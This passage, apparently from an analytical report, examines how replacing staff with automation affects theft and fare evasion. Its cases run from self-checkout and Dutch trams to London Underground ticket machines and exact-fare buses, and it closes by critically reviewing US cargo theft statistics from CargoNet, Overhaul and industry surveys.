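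Some of the variation may be real, since shops have different customers and machines. But most of it probably comes from guesswork, because video seldom shows what the customer intended. The 93 retailers in the 2022 survey put the malicious share at 48%, but this is also an opinion, mostly from people whose job is to prevent losses. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most self-checkout loss. He may well be right, but the estimates can't establish it, since some put the share from theft as high as 80%.

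Mistakes in the shop's favour offer a partial check on whether missed items are theft. At three companies in the 2018 study, 77% of scanning errors were missed items and 23% were items that customers had scanned twice. If honest people were equally likely to make either mistake, the excess of missed items would suggest a lot of theft. However, barcodes probably fail to read more often than they read twice, and customers who notice an extra charge will ask for it to be removed. The imbalance could therefore occur with or without theft.

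The list of unscanned items is ambiguous for similar reasons. The most common were reusable carrier bags, followed by loose bananas and milk, which doesn't suggest professional theft. Beer, wine, spirits and meat, which thieves favour, dominated the list by value. But the top item by value, 20-packs of Budweiser, had several barcodes on the packaging, and the retailer thought customers were scanning the wrong one.

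Bad design also causes mistakes. Gamman, Ekblom and Doruff (2020), in *Self-Checkout Loss*, studied self-checkout machines at four retailers and found that some retailers had "plonked" them wherever they would fit. A clearer layout would reduce losses from mistakes, even if it didn't deter theft.

Asking people whether they steal avoids the problem of reading intentions from video. Wolberink, Klein Kranenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Buiten beeld*, a study for the Dutch government, surveyed 500 people who admitted shoplifting in the previous five years, mostly opportunists in supermarkets. Of the opportunists, 77% thought self-checkout had made theft easier, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament about the results. In the same survey, 41% of offenders said having fewer staff in shops made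 theft more attractive. Experts doubted a link between self-checkout and theft. The survey shows that offenders noticed the opportunity, but it doesn't measure how many extra thefts followed.

Organised crime seems to account for a small share of thefts but a larger share of the value stolen. Wolberink and colleagues could not say what share of shoplifting professional gangs commit, but trade bodies and other experts told them that gangs steal less often than opportunists and take more each time. A gang would gain little from a missed scan worth €2.50. It would gain more from walkaways or from putting a cheap barcode on an expensive item, so a retailer looking for organised theft has more reason to start with those.

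Thieves never present many of the items they steal at the checkout machine. Briggs describes an analysis by Trigo, which sells camera systems that monitor whole shops, of more than 1,000 verified theft cases at European retailers. Only 20% of the stolen items were visible at checkout, because thieves had hidden the rest earlier. Trigo has a commercial reason to stress this, and the cases it verified may not be typical. Still, a thief with a bottle under his coat has to leave the shop, and a cashier beside the exit might have noticed him. These losses are part of the effect of removing cashiers, but shops can detect them only by counting stock.

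### Measures that reduced the losses

Retailers have had the most success with measures that make customers aware they are being monitored. When a screen prompts customers to check or rescan an item, more than 80% correct the mistake themselves. Some of them may have been stealing, since a thief who sees the prompt also has good reason to scan the item and pretend the error was accidental.

Prompts can only work when the system notices the missing item, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that they remove 80% of losses. Technology that identifies missed scans reduced losses by 9%, and personal displays that show customers their own image reduced them by 12%. If the two worked independently, a shop with both would cut its losses by about 20%, slightly less than the sum. Their effects may well overlap, since both make the same people more careful.

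Convenience Store points out that most systems that detect missed scans do nothing about walkaways, because the customer has scanned everything. Usually the customer tries to pay, the payment fails, and the customer leaves with the shopping, perhaps without noticing. Some shops train staff to ask, "Would you like a receipt?" This gives an honest customer a chance to pay and lets a dishonest one know that somebody has been watching, much like the accountant's offer of help in Felson's department store.

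Exit gates are a more forceful remedy. One retailer had 28% fewer walkaways after it installed them, and The Grocer also reports that losses at a store with gates fell by 0.3% to 0.4% of sales over 12 months. The drop in walkaways can't explain a fall that large, because a 28% reduction would save 0.3% of sales only if walkaways had been costing the store more than 1% of its sales. The gates may also have stopped people who had never gone to a till, or the retailer may have chosen a store with unusually high losses, which would probably have come down anyway. A retailer should try gates in several stores and compare them with similar stores that have none before assuming the same saving elsewhere.

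When ECR Retail Loss asked retailers in 2018 what mattered most, they ranked supervisors first. The retailers thought one supervisor could look after five or six machines. A shop that keeps to this ratio still pays for some of the human oversight it set out to remove, so any estimate of its wage savings should subtract the supervisors' pay.

All these results may fade as shoppers adapt. Retailers in Hopkins's study expected more people to switch barcodes, stack products so that one hides another from the camera, or make payments fail on purpose. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that crime moves to another place, target or method after one opportunity closes. A shop that counts only missed scans could record a success while the same customers steal in a different way, so tests of any anti-theft measure should include the store's total shrink.

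### Shops without a checkout

Some shops have removed the checkout as well as the cashier. In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors record what customers pick up, and the system charges them after they leave. Customers don't scan anything, so they can't make scanning errors, the most common kind at self-checkout. Entry can also be stricter than in an ordinary shop. Fortune (2024) reports that the owner of Downtown Spirits, a Seattle shop, expected less shoplifting because customers have to give their card and personal details.

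In the best-known failure, in 2018, CNBC reporters left an Amazon shop with a yogurt that the system had not charged them for. The incident shows that the system could miss an item, but not how often it did. An owner's expectation doesn't measure losses either. To compare losses in these shops with losses at self-checkout, a retailer would need full stock counts and would have to separate items the sensors missed from goods taken by people who got in without registering.

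Amazon may not have removed the people from its cashierless grocery stores. TechSpot reports that remote workers in India had been doing the cashiers' work before Amazon gave up the system in these stores in 2024. If so, the stores had only moved their guardians to remote screens, where customers couldn't see them.

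## Learning from earlier automation in transport and payments

Transport companies began replacing staff with machines decades before most shops had self-checkout, and some later reversed the decision. An estimator can use these cases as comparisons, but needs to check whether anyone counted crime before and after staff were replaced, and what else changed in between. Few of the well-known cases have both reliable counts and few other changes over the same period.

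### Dutch trams and buses

From 1963, Dutch public transport companies saved money by removing conductors and having drivers sell and check tickets. In 1966 they added machines for passengers to stamp their own tickets. They also introduced trams with several doors, so passengers could board without passing the driver. Fare-dodging and vandalism grew, and van Andel (1988), in *Crime prevention that works*, attributes this largely to the loss of supervision.

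In 1984, a Dutch government committee on petty crime recommended that people take back some of the work that had been automated. It applied the ideas of British researchers, whose *Crime as Opportunity* (1976) had compared buses with and without conductors. Such a comparison can mislead if companies keep conductors on the quieter routes. Dutch evaluators avoided this problem by counting fare-dodgers on the same networks before and after staff returned.

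Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague hired about 1,200 young people to patrol trams and metros. All bus passengers again had to board past the driver and show a ticket. The table shows the share of passengers without a valid ticket in random checks from 1985 to November 1986.

| Service | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam metro | 23.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Amsterdam trams | 17.7% | 9.0% | 49% |
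| Amsterdam buses | 9.2% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Rotterdam metro | 4.0% | 2.6% | 35% |
| Rotterdam trams | 5.8% | 3.7% | 36% |
| Rotterdam buses | 3.8% | 1.3% | 66% |
| The Hague trams | 13.7% | 9.5% | 31% |
| The Hague buses | 14.1% | 2.4% | 83% |

In each city the buses improved most, because a driver sees everybody who boards, while a patrol sees only the people on one tram. The Hague's trams improved least. Its patrols rode in pairs for the whole route and could cover at most a fifth of the trams, so people without tickets could spot a patrol and wait for the next tram. The patrols also could not fine anyone, so the worst a fare-dodger could expect was having to buy a ticket or get off. Amsterdam's patrols could fine people and moved between trams at random.

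Rotterdam already had relatively many inspectors, which is probably why it had less fare-dodging to begin with and gained only one to three percentage points. A company that relies on Amsterdam's figures will expect far too much if it doesn't have a similar starting point.

The Dutch counts began more than twenty years after the conductors left, so they measure the effect of bringing staff back, which may differ in size from the effect of removing them. Passengers had had two decades to get used to travelling free, and even after the patrols started, a quarter of them thought fare-dodging was acceptable in some situations. Such habits probably take years to form. If so, losses just after staff are removed would be smaller than the Dutch figures suggest.

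Violence also seems to have fallen. In 1985, 11% of passengers had seen somebody attacked or harassed in the previous three months, and 5% had been victims themselves. A year later the figures were 3% and 2%. However, there was no comparison city, and some of the new staff had already started work when the first survey took place. The share of passengers who sometimes felt unsafe fell only slightly, from 27% to 24%.

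The results for vandalism were inconsistent. The best test compared two almost identical Amsterdam tram lines for three weeks. Patrols were on board one line 29% of the time and never boarded the other, where the trams took about 15% longer to clean. In Rotterdam, where staff stood permanently in the metro stations, graffiti inside the stations fell by roughly 30%, but the number of broken windows at tram and bus shelters in the street doubled. Some vandals may have moved outside. The companies were also fitting tougher materials, such as hard seats that vandals could not slash, so van Andel drew no firm conclusion about the cost of damage.

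The patrols cost 49 million guilders a year and brought in between 14.5 and 16.5 million, mostly from extra fares. Van Andel also mentions a saving of 21 million guilders in unemployment benefit, which looks too high. Only half of the recruits had been unemployed, so the saving would be about 35,000 guilders for each of them, almost as much as it cost to employ a recruit. The figure would make sense only if the other recruits had left jobs that unemployed people then filled. Even counting the full 21 million, the patrols lost at least 11 million guilders a year. The bus procedure also lost money, costing 6.1 million guilders and recovering 3.6 million in fares. Part of the cost came from buses standing longer at stops and some routes needing extra buses.

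Removing the conductors may have been the right decision financially, even though it led to more fare-dodging, because the wages saved were probably larger than the lost fares and repair bills. That calculation leaves out the attacks, which harmed passengers and staff rather than the companies' finances.

The Pennsylvania Turnpike removed its toll collectors in 2020 and now bills drivers who have no electronic tag by reading their number plates. These drivers once had to stop at a booth, but now they can ignore the bill. Unpaid tolls at the end of a year are a poor measure of evasion, since some drivers pay late and some bills go to an old address. Anyone estimating evasion should follow one month's bills until nearly all the payments have come in, then compare the amount still unpaid with the collectors' wages.

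### Tickets and coins on the London Underground

At the end of the 1980s the London Underground installed new ticket machines throughout the network and automatic gates at 63 busy central stations. These changes made one kind of fraud easier and another much harder. Hansard's *London Regional Transport*, a written answer in the British Parliament, puts the approved investment in the new ticketing system at £135 million.

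The ticket machines accepted fake 50p coins, known as slugs, that were easy to make. A minister described people wrapping 10p coins in silver paper (Hansard, 1993), which a clerk would have noticed at once. *Subway Slugs* (Clarke, Cody and Natarajan, 1994) used the distribution of the slugs to work out who was passing them. Ordinary passengers and delinquents may have passed most of them, but organised groups also took large sums from machines at particular clusters of stations.

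The Underground modified the machines, and the researchers looked for two kinds of displacement. Offenders might take their 50p slugs to stations with unmodified machines, or switch to fake £1 coins, which were much harder to make. Some did move between stations until the Underground finished the modifications. Fake £1 coins also appeared soon after the 50p slugs stopped, and the organised groups were the obvious suspects. But the fake £1 coins turned up at different stations, so the researchers concluded that they would have appeared anyway. This inference assumes that the groups stayed in their old territory, because a group that changed both its coin and its stations would look like a new one.

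Clarke and his co-authors thought the Underground could have foreseen the problem when designing the machines and might have prevented it by spending more on them. It had some warning, since *London Underground Uses Ticket-Issuing Machines* (1928) describes the network's earliest ticket machines as open to fraud by slugs. Sixty years later the designers had to relearn this, and honest passengers were also affected. In the same 1993 debate, a peer complained that some machines marked "Exact money only" would not take a 50p coin.

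The gates were more successful. *Fare Evasion and Automatic Ticket Collection on the London Underground* (Clarke, 1993) reports that surveys by the Underground's managers before and after the installation suggested a two-thirds fall in fare evasion. Evasion had cost £25 million in 1987. A two-thirds cut in that sum would have saved about £17 million a year and repaid the system's £135 million cost in eight years. The true saving was probably lower, because most stations outside the centre had no gates. But the £135 million also paid for ticket machines that the Underground needed anyway, and Clarke expected the extra revenue to cover the cost of the gates themselves fairly soon.

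The ticket machines and the gates had such different effects because they changed different parts of the worker's job. The ticket machine was worse than clerks at a check they did well. The gate checked every passenger, which a ticket collector at a crowded barrier can't do. A similar difference appears in a British Columbia audit listed in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Situational Crime Prevention Evaluation Database*. Adding attendants to a ferry service cut fare evasion by 20%, while a redesigned fare card that made invalid fares easier to spot cut it by 67%.

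Stronger barriers don't always add much. Weidner (1996), in *Target-Hardening at a New York City Subway Station*, compared a station that had new full-height turnstiles with two neighbouring stations. The turnstiles were only "somewhat effective", and some people thought they made the station look like a prison. New York later field-tested prototypes of its automated fare system to find ways of limiting abuse, then installed the system between 1994 and 1997. *Measuring and Controlling Subway Fare Evasion* (2012) gives an average evasion rate of about 1.3% roughly fifteen years after the installation. This suggests that testing a system against cheats before launch can prevent early losses like those London had with its coins. However, a city's evasion rate also depends on policing and public attitudes, and can change later.

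New payment methods create new forms of fare evasion. Transport for London has identified some that are specific to contactless cards, according to its *Revenue protection*. The same document attributes about half of all violence and aggression towards staff to fare evasion and payment disputes. Staff who check tickets therefore prevent fare evasion but risk being attacked or abused, and a company that brings them back, as the Dutch did, should count both effects.

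### Taking the cash away from bus drivers

American bus drivers in the 1960s carried change, which made them targets for robbery. Robberies and assaults on them increased fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers* (1971). In May 1968 a robber in Washington, D.C., shot a driver, and eight days later another driver was murdered. Washington's buses stopped giving change soon afterwards, and many other cities did the same within a year. Passengers had to put the exact fare into a locked box that the driver couldn't open.

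*The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) reports that New York had almost no bus robberies at the start of 1968, but 67 a month just before exact fares began in August 1969. Afterwards there were never more than seven a month, a fall of about 90%. It also cites a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities in which monthly robberies were 98% lower on average after the change.

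Cities tended to act when robberies were at their worst, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The comparison periods were also short, covering one to six months before the change and four to nine months after it. But it is hard to see how chance could produce an average fall of 98% across 15 cities, and the simple explanation is that drivers no longer had anything to steal.

The locked fare box is usually the first example people give of automation reducing crime, but it removed only the target and left the driver in place as a guardian. A driverless bus would remove both, so its operator can't expect to repeat the 98% reduction, and its passengers would lose whatever protection the driver gave them.

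It is less clear what the robbers did next, but some had apparently moved from the subway to the buses and then went back. Robberies on the New York subway were growing at 46% a year in the year before exact fares and at 92% afterwards. A police officer told *The New York Times* that the men who used to hold up buses and taxis had moved to the subway's change booths. Chaiken and colleagues found that subway robberies between 1965 and 1971 followed a trend of about 56% growth a year, falling below it only in 1968 and 1969, when bus robberies were common. The rise after exact fares was therefore mostly a return to the old trend, and it was much smaller than the fall on the buses.

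An analyst with only two years of figures would have agreed with the police officer. Six years of figures lead to a different conclusion, but it assumes that the 56% trend would have continued through the gap, and the researchers could not explain why robberies were growing so fast.

They also found that a bus company that stops carrying cash protects its own drivers and has no reason to care if the robbers go elsewhere. Somebody in charge of buses, taxis and subways together might have rejected exact fares, or might have wanted extra protection for the subway at the same time. Forecasters therefore need to decide whose losses to count before they look at the numbers.

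In a similar example with a longer record, robberies of Australian betting shops fell by 65% over ten years after the shops reduced the cash they held, while robberies of other commercial premises increased. The Center's database notes that the increase elsewhere is consistent with displacement. The increase could also reflect a general rise in robbery that did not affect the betting shops.

Cash machines changed the target in another way, by moving withdrawals out of banks, where staff could see what was happening, and often onto the street, where a robber could take the money from the customer. *Product Life Cycles and Crime* (Guerette and Clarke, 2003) examines these robberies and their later decline. Robbery of all kinds was falling in American cities during the 1990s, so only a steeper fall at cash machines than in other street robberies would be evidence that better lighting, siting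 or cameras worked. A shop bears the loss of stock stolen at self-checkout, but a customer robbed at a cash machine may lose the money and be injured, and neither the theft nor the injury has to appear in the bank's records.

### The lockdowns of 2020

Within about a fortnight, the Covid lockdowns sent millions of people home, where they could protect their own property, and left offices and shops unattended. If guardians matter as much as routine activity theory predicts, burglary should have fallen in homes and risen in business premises.

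*Exploring the Immediate Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime* (Campedelli, Aziani and Favarin, 2020) used three years of daily records from Los Angeles to predict how much crime there would have been without the restrictions. *Initial evidence on the relationship between the coronavirus pandemic and crime* (Ashby, 2020) made similar forecasts for 16 large American cities, though not for every crime in every city. Ashby treated a change as significant only if crime stayed outside the forecast's 99% range for at least two consecutive weeks.

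| Crime | Los Angeles, 4–28 March | Several cities, up to 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 31–32% lower | No result |
| Theft | 24–25% lower | Theft from vehicles lower in eight cities, significantly in three |
| Robbery | 19–21% lower | No result |
| Burglary | No clear change | Homes: below forecast in eight of 11 cities, significantly in three. Other buildings: above forecast in ten of 11, significantly in one |
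| Vehicle theft | No clear change | Significantly higher in two cities and lower in two |
| Serious assault | No clear change | No significant change |
| Homicide | No clear change | Included in serious assault |

The large falls in shoplifting and robbery in Los Angeles are weak evidence about the effect of guardians, because offenders, targets and guardians all moved at once. Shops closed or limited the number of customers, so there were fewer chances to shoplift, and there were fewer people on the street to rob. When a company automates a job, by contrast, the goods stay where they are and potential thieves carry on with their normal lives.

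Burglary of non-residential buildings is the closest parallel to automation, because stock often remained in the buildings after staff had gone home. Ashby found less of an effect than the theory suggests. Burglaries were above the forecast in ten of the 11 cities, but only the rise in Minneapolis was significant.

Ten out of 11 is still an unusual result. If each city had been equally likely to finish above or below its forecast, the chance of at least ten finishing above would be about 0.6%. But the cities were not independent, because the same national events affected them all and the forecasting method could have been slightly wrong everywhere. The figures are best read as weak evidence of a modest rise, and they do not support the expectation that burglary will double when the staff leave.

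The effect might have been small for two reasons. Ashby suggests that these burglaries may be concentrated in places such as pharmacies and liquor stores, which stayed open. Most burglars of business premises also probably came at night before the pandemic, when the staff were already at home, so the lockdown changed only the daytime hours. Similarly, if a warehouse automates its day shift and nobody was there at night before, the night-time risk stays about the same.

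The two studies disagree about Los Angeles. Ashby found that home burglaries fell to about half the forecast and vehicle thefts rose significantly, while Campedelli and colleagues found no clear change in burglary or vehicle theft. Campedelli and colleagues' data end nine days after California ordered people to stay at home. They also counted home burglaries together with all others, so a rise in other burglaries could have hidden a fall in home burglaries. Anyone who relied only on this earlier study would have missed two of the larger changes in the city.

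### Does crime rise and then fall?

The London ticket machines fit Pease's idea of a crime harvest well. The machines were new, offenders quickly learned to use slugs in them, and this stopped when the Underground modified them.

The other cases fit less well. Bus drivers had carried change long before 1968, so the robberies can't have been a reaction to a new product. Dutch fare-dodging lasted for about twenty years, a very long harvest, and fell only after the government paid for staff that the companies would not have hired themselves. At self-checkout, losses per euro of sales had still not fallen by 2024.

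Crime fell in these cases when somebody changed the system, and how quickly that happened depended a good deal on who was losing money or getting hurt. The Underground was losing cash from its own machines. Bus companies faced drivers who had seen colleagues shot. Dutch operators tolerated losing fares that were worth less than the wages of the staff who would have collected them. Forecasters should include a later fall in crime only if they can name who will pay for the protection and explain how the payer will benefit.

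The famous cases are also probably famous because they ended well. The study of exact fares reached many readers through a 1992 collection called *Situational Crime Prevention: Successful Case Studies*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's database has a neutral title, but only two of 30 consecutive entries plainly report no benefit: a police campaign to make drivers lock their cars, and a New Zealand scheme to protect homes from burglars. A few others are mixed. This imbalance can arise without anyone hiding failures, because researchers usually arrive when a company introduces a remedy, which it does when losses are high. A company that puts up with its losses or scraps the machine gives them nothing to evaluate.

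The 15-city figure for exact fares is less open to this objection because it covers a group of cities that made the same change, rather than one picked out afterwards. It still leaves out cities that kept giving change, where robberies might also have fallen from their peak. A better test of the harvest would track losses for ten years on every transport network that installed ticket machines in a given decade, including networks that did nothing to reduce them.

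Until somebody does this, the timing of the rise is as uncertain as that of the fall. One clue comes from the New York subway in 1965, when the city put police on nearly every train and at nearly every station between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Serious crime fell at night, but for about eight months it also fell during the day, when there were no extra police. Chaiken and colleagues called this a phantom effect and thought offenders needed that long to work out when the police were there.

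Offenders may be just as slow to notice that a guardian has gone. If they take eight months, a six-month trial without staff will end while offenders are still deterred by the staff who were removed. Organised thieves would probably learn faster than the teenagers who robbed subway passengers, especially if the company announces the change publicly.

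## Reading cargo theft data before using it as a baseline

A haulier can't tell whether theft has risen since automation replaced its drivers unless it knows how much there was before. A shop gets that figure from its stock count, but freight has no measure as good. Estimates of annual American cargo theft losses range from $725 million to $35 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts and how it estimates missing data, so an estimator should check both before using a figure as a baseline.

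### Who counts cargo theft

The most widely quoted figures come from CargoNet, a database owned by Verisk, which sells data and analysis to insurers. Carriers, brokers and police forces send it reports from the United States and Canada. CargoNet records each report as an "event", which need not be a theft. Verisk CargoNet's *2024 Supply Chain Risk Report* lists nine categories of event, including burglary and fictitious pickups, in which a criminal poses as the legitimate carrier and collects the load, but also broken seals, suspicious activity and intelligence. Verisk (2026) reported 3,594 events for 2025, of which 2,646, or 74%, were confirmed thefts. The number of events had hardly changed since 2024, while confirmed thefts had risen by 18%.

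Overhaul, a supply chain security firm in Texas, publishes a rival count that covers only the United States.

Insurers count claims, which leave out many small thefts. Short and Murray found that only 56.3% of carriers with experience of theft and 36.4% of logistics firms reported every incident to their insurer. FreightWaves' *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported* attributes underreporting to fear of higher premiums and to deductibles, the part of a loss that the carrier pays itself. Nine insurers told Short and Murray they had received 135 claims on 19,779 policies in 2023. That is 0.7%, although a summary in Short and Murray's report misprints it as 0.07%. This figure isn't a theft rate, because a policy may cover one truck or a thousand.

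The police hear about more thefts. In the same survey, 82.2% of carriers and 53.3% of logistics firms said they reported every theft to the police. But thieves often move goods across several jurisdictions, and states treat the offence differently. Georgia, for example, made cargo theft a separate crime in 2014, and Texas did so in 2015. Short and Murray recommend having a federal agency collect the reports in one place, which suggests that police records don't yet add up to a national count.

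CargoNet comes closest to a baseline, but a voluntary database does not give a crime rate. The count may rise without any extra theft when a large carrier joins, and it will fall if members stop reporting small losses. It is also not adjusted for how much freight was on the road.

### CargoNet's figures for 2025 and 2026

The quarterly figures below are as first published. Verisk published the first-quarter figures in April (Verisk, 2026) and the second-quarter figures in August (Verisk, 2026). The third-quarter event count and the nine-month totals come from Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026), and the third-quarter loss comes from Guthrie's *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (2026).

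| Period | Events | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 3,594 | nearly $725 million |
| January to March 2026 | 767 | $131.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | 677 | $304.6 million |
| July to September 2026 | 547 | $230.1 million |
| Sum of the three quarters | 1,991 | $666.3 million |
| January to September 2026, as published in November | 2,072 | $718.9 million |

Compared with the first nine months of 2025, events fell by 25% and estimated losses rose by 39%.

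The nine-month total contains 81 more events than the three quarters added together. Some victims report late, so the count for any quarter keeps growing after Verisk publishes it. Verisk allows for this by comparing periods at equivalent cut-off dates. For the second quarter, for example, it compared the reports it had by 27 July 2026 with those it had by 27 July 2025. Comparing a new count with last year's final one will show a fall even if the actual number of events is the same.

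Even the official comparisons can be hard to reproduce. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Holds Steady in Q3* (2025) gave 772 events for the third quarter of 2025. The 547 events a year later are 29% fewer than that, but Verisk reported a 33% fall, which implies about 816 events in the earlier quarter. A later cut-off date would explain the difference.

### How CargoNet estimates losses

CargoNet appears to calculate annual losses by multiplying the average value of a theft by the number of thefts, rather than by adding up what thieves took. For 2025, 2,646 confirmed thefts at an average of $273,990 come to $725 million. The same calculation reproduces the 2024 total to within about $1 million. For the second quarter of 2026, 378 thefts and 158 fictitious pickups at an average of $564,009 come to $302 million, close to the published $304.6 million.

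The average covers only thefts with a documented value. If CargoNet applies it to all the others, the total depends on the assumption that thefts without a documented value were worth as much, on average, as those with one.

The four quarterly values in the 2024 report add up to about $230 million, but its total for the year is $454.9 million. Heavy Duty Trucking had earlier reported a loss of $154.6 million for the first quarter, which the annual report puts at $79.7 million. Both times the smaller figure is about half the larger one. The most likely explanation is that the smaller figures include only thefts with a documented value, which are about half of all thefts. If half of thefts still had a documented value in 2025, and the rest were worth half as much on average, the year's losses would have been about $544 million.

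A few very large thefts also pull up the average loss, which reached $448,456 in the first nine months of 2026. Suppose thieves take nine loads worth $50,000 each and one worth $4 million. The average loss is $445,000, about nine times what most of the victims lost. Verisk acknowledged that a small number of multimillion-dollar thefts had heavily influenced its second-quarter average. Documented thefts of $1 million or more rose to 19 in the third quarter, from nine a year earlier.

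The multiplication gives these thefts even more weight. If only half of all thefts have a documented value, a single documented theft of $20 million adds about $40 million to the national estimate. This may be why the 81 extra events in the nine-month total came with an extra $53 million, or about $650,000 each. Some of that money probably comes from applying a higher average to thefts CargoNet already knew about.

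The average value of a theft also depends on whom one asks, as the figures for 2023 show.

| Source | Average per theft or claim, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Carriers in Short and Murray's survey | $29,108 |
| Insurers in the same survey, per claim paid | $46,000 |
| Logistics firms in the same survey | $95,351 |
| CargoNet, thefts with a documented value | $187,895 |

Carriers lose many partial loads, while logistics firms mostly lose full loads to fraud. Short and Murray also quote an average loss of $116,397 from CargoNet's 2023 data. They seem to have divided the total loss by all 2,852 events, including those in which nobody stole anything.

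### Where the $6.6 billion comes from

The claim that cargo theft costs the American trucking industry $6.6 billion a year comes from Short and Murray's survey. Thirty-one carriers that had suffered thefts in 2023 reported losses totaling $16.2 million. They had 42,115 trucks, so the loss was $383.60 per truck.

Short and Murray then scaled this up to the country's roughly 2.76 million combination trucks (tractors that pull trailers). They had to decide what share of these trucks belonged to carriers with thefts. In the survey, 43% of carriers had a theft that year, but those carriers owned 89% of the trucks. Using 43% gives a national loss of $457 million, while using 89% gives $937 million.

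Finally, they added indirect costs of three to six times the value of the goods. This produced a range of $1.8 billion to $6.6 billion, with indirect costs making up about 86% of the upper figure.

The multiplier comes from a study of a different crime. *The economic costs and implications of high-technology hardware theft* (Dertouzos, Larson and Ebener, 1999) surveyed 95 makers of computers, chips and disk drives. The makers' indirect losses included lost and displaced sales, security and insurance, according to Kuhl's *Another Tech Dilemma*. A stolen processor resold on the grey market may well cost its maker a sale, but a stolen pallet of frozen chicken probably does not cost the food industry six times its price. The multiplier is especially unsuitable for comparing a driver with a machine because it already includes spending on security, so an estimator who adds the price of new locks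 and cameras will count some of that spending twice.

Published accounts soon dropped the lower end of the range. The press release from ATRI (2025), the institute that published the survey, put the cost at "as high as $6.6 billion", or more than $18 million a day. A few months later, Fortune's headline *Cargo theft costs U.S. trucking $18 million a day* (2026) presented the upper limit as fact. ThaiCERT's *Cyberattacks Fuel Cargo Theft in the Logistics Industry, Causing Billions in Losses* (2026) then gave about $6.6 billion as North America's losses in 2025 from thefts that began with a computer intrusion, although the survey had asked about thefts of every kind in 2023.

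CargoNet's estimate for 2023 was $332 million (Federal Maritime Commission, 2024), so the $6.6 billion is about 20 times as large. The high estimate of stolen goods is 2.8 times CargoNet's figure, and only that difference relates to unreported theft. The rest of the gap comes from adding indirect costs, which multiplies the high estimate by seven.

The survey's estimate may still be too high or too low. Carriers that have lost cargo have more reason to respond, which would inflate the estimate. But the survey leaves out the separate losses of logistics firms and everything stolen from smaller trucks.

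Larger figures have weaker support. Citing the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurers' organisation, a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that cargo theft is a $15 billion to $35 billion industry. Heavy Duty Trucking attributes a similar range, $15 billion to $30 billion, to the FBI. Even $15 billion would be more than $5,400 a year for every combination truck in the country, 14 times the loss per truck among the carriers that had thefts. Theft from other kinds of freight can't easily account for the difference, since Short and Murray put railway losses at little more than $100 million in 2024.

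Official reports can also repeat a number without confirming it. Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026) describes a Transportation Department report to Congress that gives the same $725 million, and the same rises in thefts and losses, as CargoNet. According to the article, experts think real losses could be 10 to 15 times higher because so many companies don't report them. Short and Murray's results suggest that this estimate confuses the number of thefts with their value. Scaled up in the same way as the losses, their survey implies between 15,700 and 32,200 thefts in 2023, roughly five to eleven times the number of events CargoNet recorded. But the stolen goods were worth only 1.4 to 2.8 times CargoNet's figure, so the unreported thefts must be mostly small.

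### Where CargoNet and Overhaul disagree

In the third quarter of 2026, Overhaul recorded 629 incidents in the United States, 8% fewer than a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops* (2026). CargoNet recorded 547 in the United States and Canada, down 33%.

In Overhaul's data, the share of incidents at truck stops and fuel stations rose from 7.3% to 20.7%. Pilferage from parked trailers made up 82.1% of these thefts. Guthrie (2026), in *Overhaul*, reported that thefts at truck stops had nearly tripled. A share can triple without any extra thefts if thefts elsewhere fall, so I estimated the counts. Total incidents fell 8% to 629, which implies about 684 a year earlier. Thefts at truck stops and fuel stations therefore rose from about 50 to about 130, or 2.6 times as many, so Guthrie's claim is roughly right.

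The same check on CargoNet's data gives a different result for fictitious pickups, whose number probably fell slightly even though their share of events rose from 18% to about 25%. Claims Journal describes them as "on the rise", but 18% of 816 events is about 147, and 25% of 547 is about 137. Their share rose because other events fell much faster.

CargoNet also ranks truck stops second among theft locations, after warehouses and distribution centres, but it had already done so in 2024. The two firms differ more over geography. Overhaul places 24.3% of its incidents, about 153 thefts, in Texas, while CargoNet counts 43 there. New Jersey ranks second in CargoNet's data, with 46 thefts, but isn't among Overhaul's top five states, the last of which is Tennessee with about 25. A study of Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas would therefore have a very different baseline depending on which firm's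 data it used.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. According to Land Line's *Could the cargo theft problem actually get worse?* (2026), Overhaul's count rose by 16% to 2,576 in 2025, while CargoNet's events were flat. But CargoNet's confirmed thefts rose by 18% to 2,646, so on that measure the two firms nearly agree. Definitions explain less of the gap in 2026. In the second quarter, Overhaul's count fell by 5% and CargoNet's by 26%, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Overhaul ranks cargo theft high risk in the second half of 2026*. Counting only CargoNet's thefts and fictitious pickups reduces its fall to 18%, which is still more than three times Overhaul's.

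Judging by the Texas figures, each firm seems to record many thefts that the other misses, presumably because different companies report to them. Researchers could estimate how many thefts both firms miss by matching individual thefts across the two lists. If each firm recorded 600 thefts in a quarter and 200 were on both lists, each would have found a third of the other's thefts, and the estimated total would be 1,800. This method assumes that thefts on one list are no more likely than other thefts to be on the second. Large thefts probably get onto both, so the real total would be higher.

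Verisk sells help with preventing theft and recovering stolen cargo, and Overhaul sells shipment monitoring and risk management. Both firms therefore have reason to keep customers worried, and this shows in how they present falling theft counts. Overhaul still rated the threat as high after its count fell, and a Verisk vice president warned that "lower incident volume should not be mistaken for lower risk". But both firms published the falls, so their counts are probably more trustworthy than their descriptions of the threat. Neither firm lets outsiders check its counts against the original reports.

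### From a count to a rate per load

A theft rate per load is the number of thefts divided by the number of loads that thieves could have stolen. Both numbers have to cover the same carriers, places, goods and period. Cargo theft reports almost never include the denominator.

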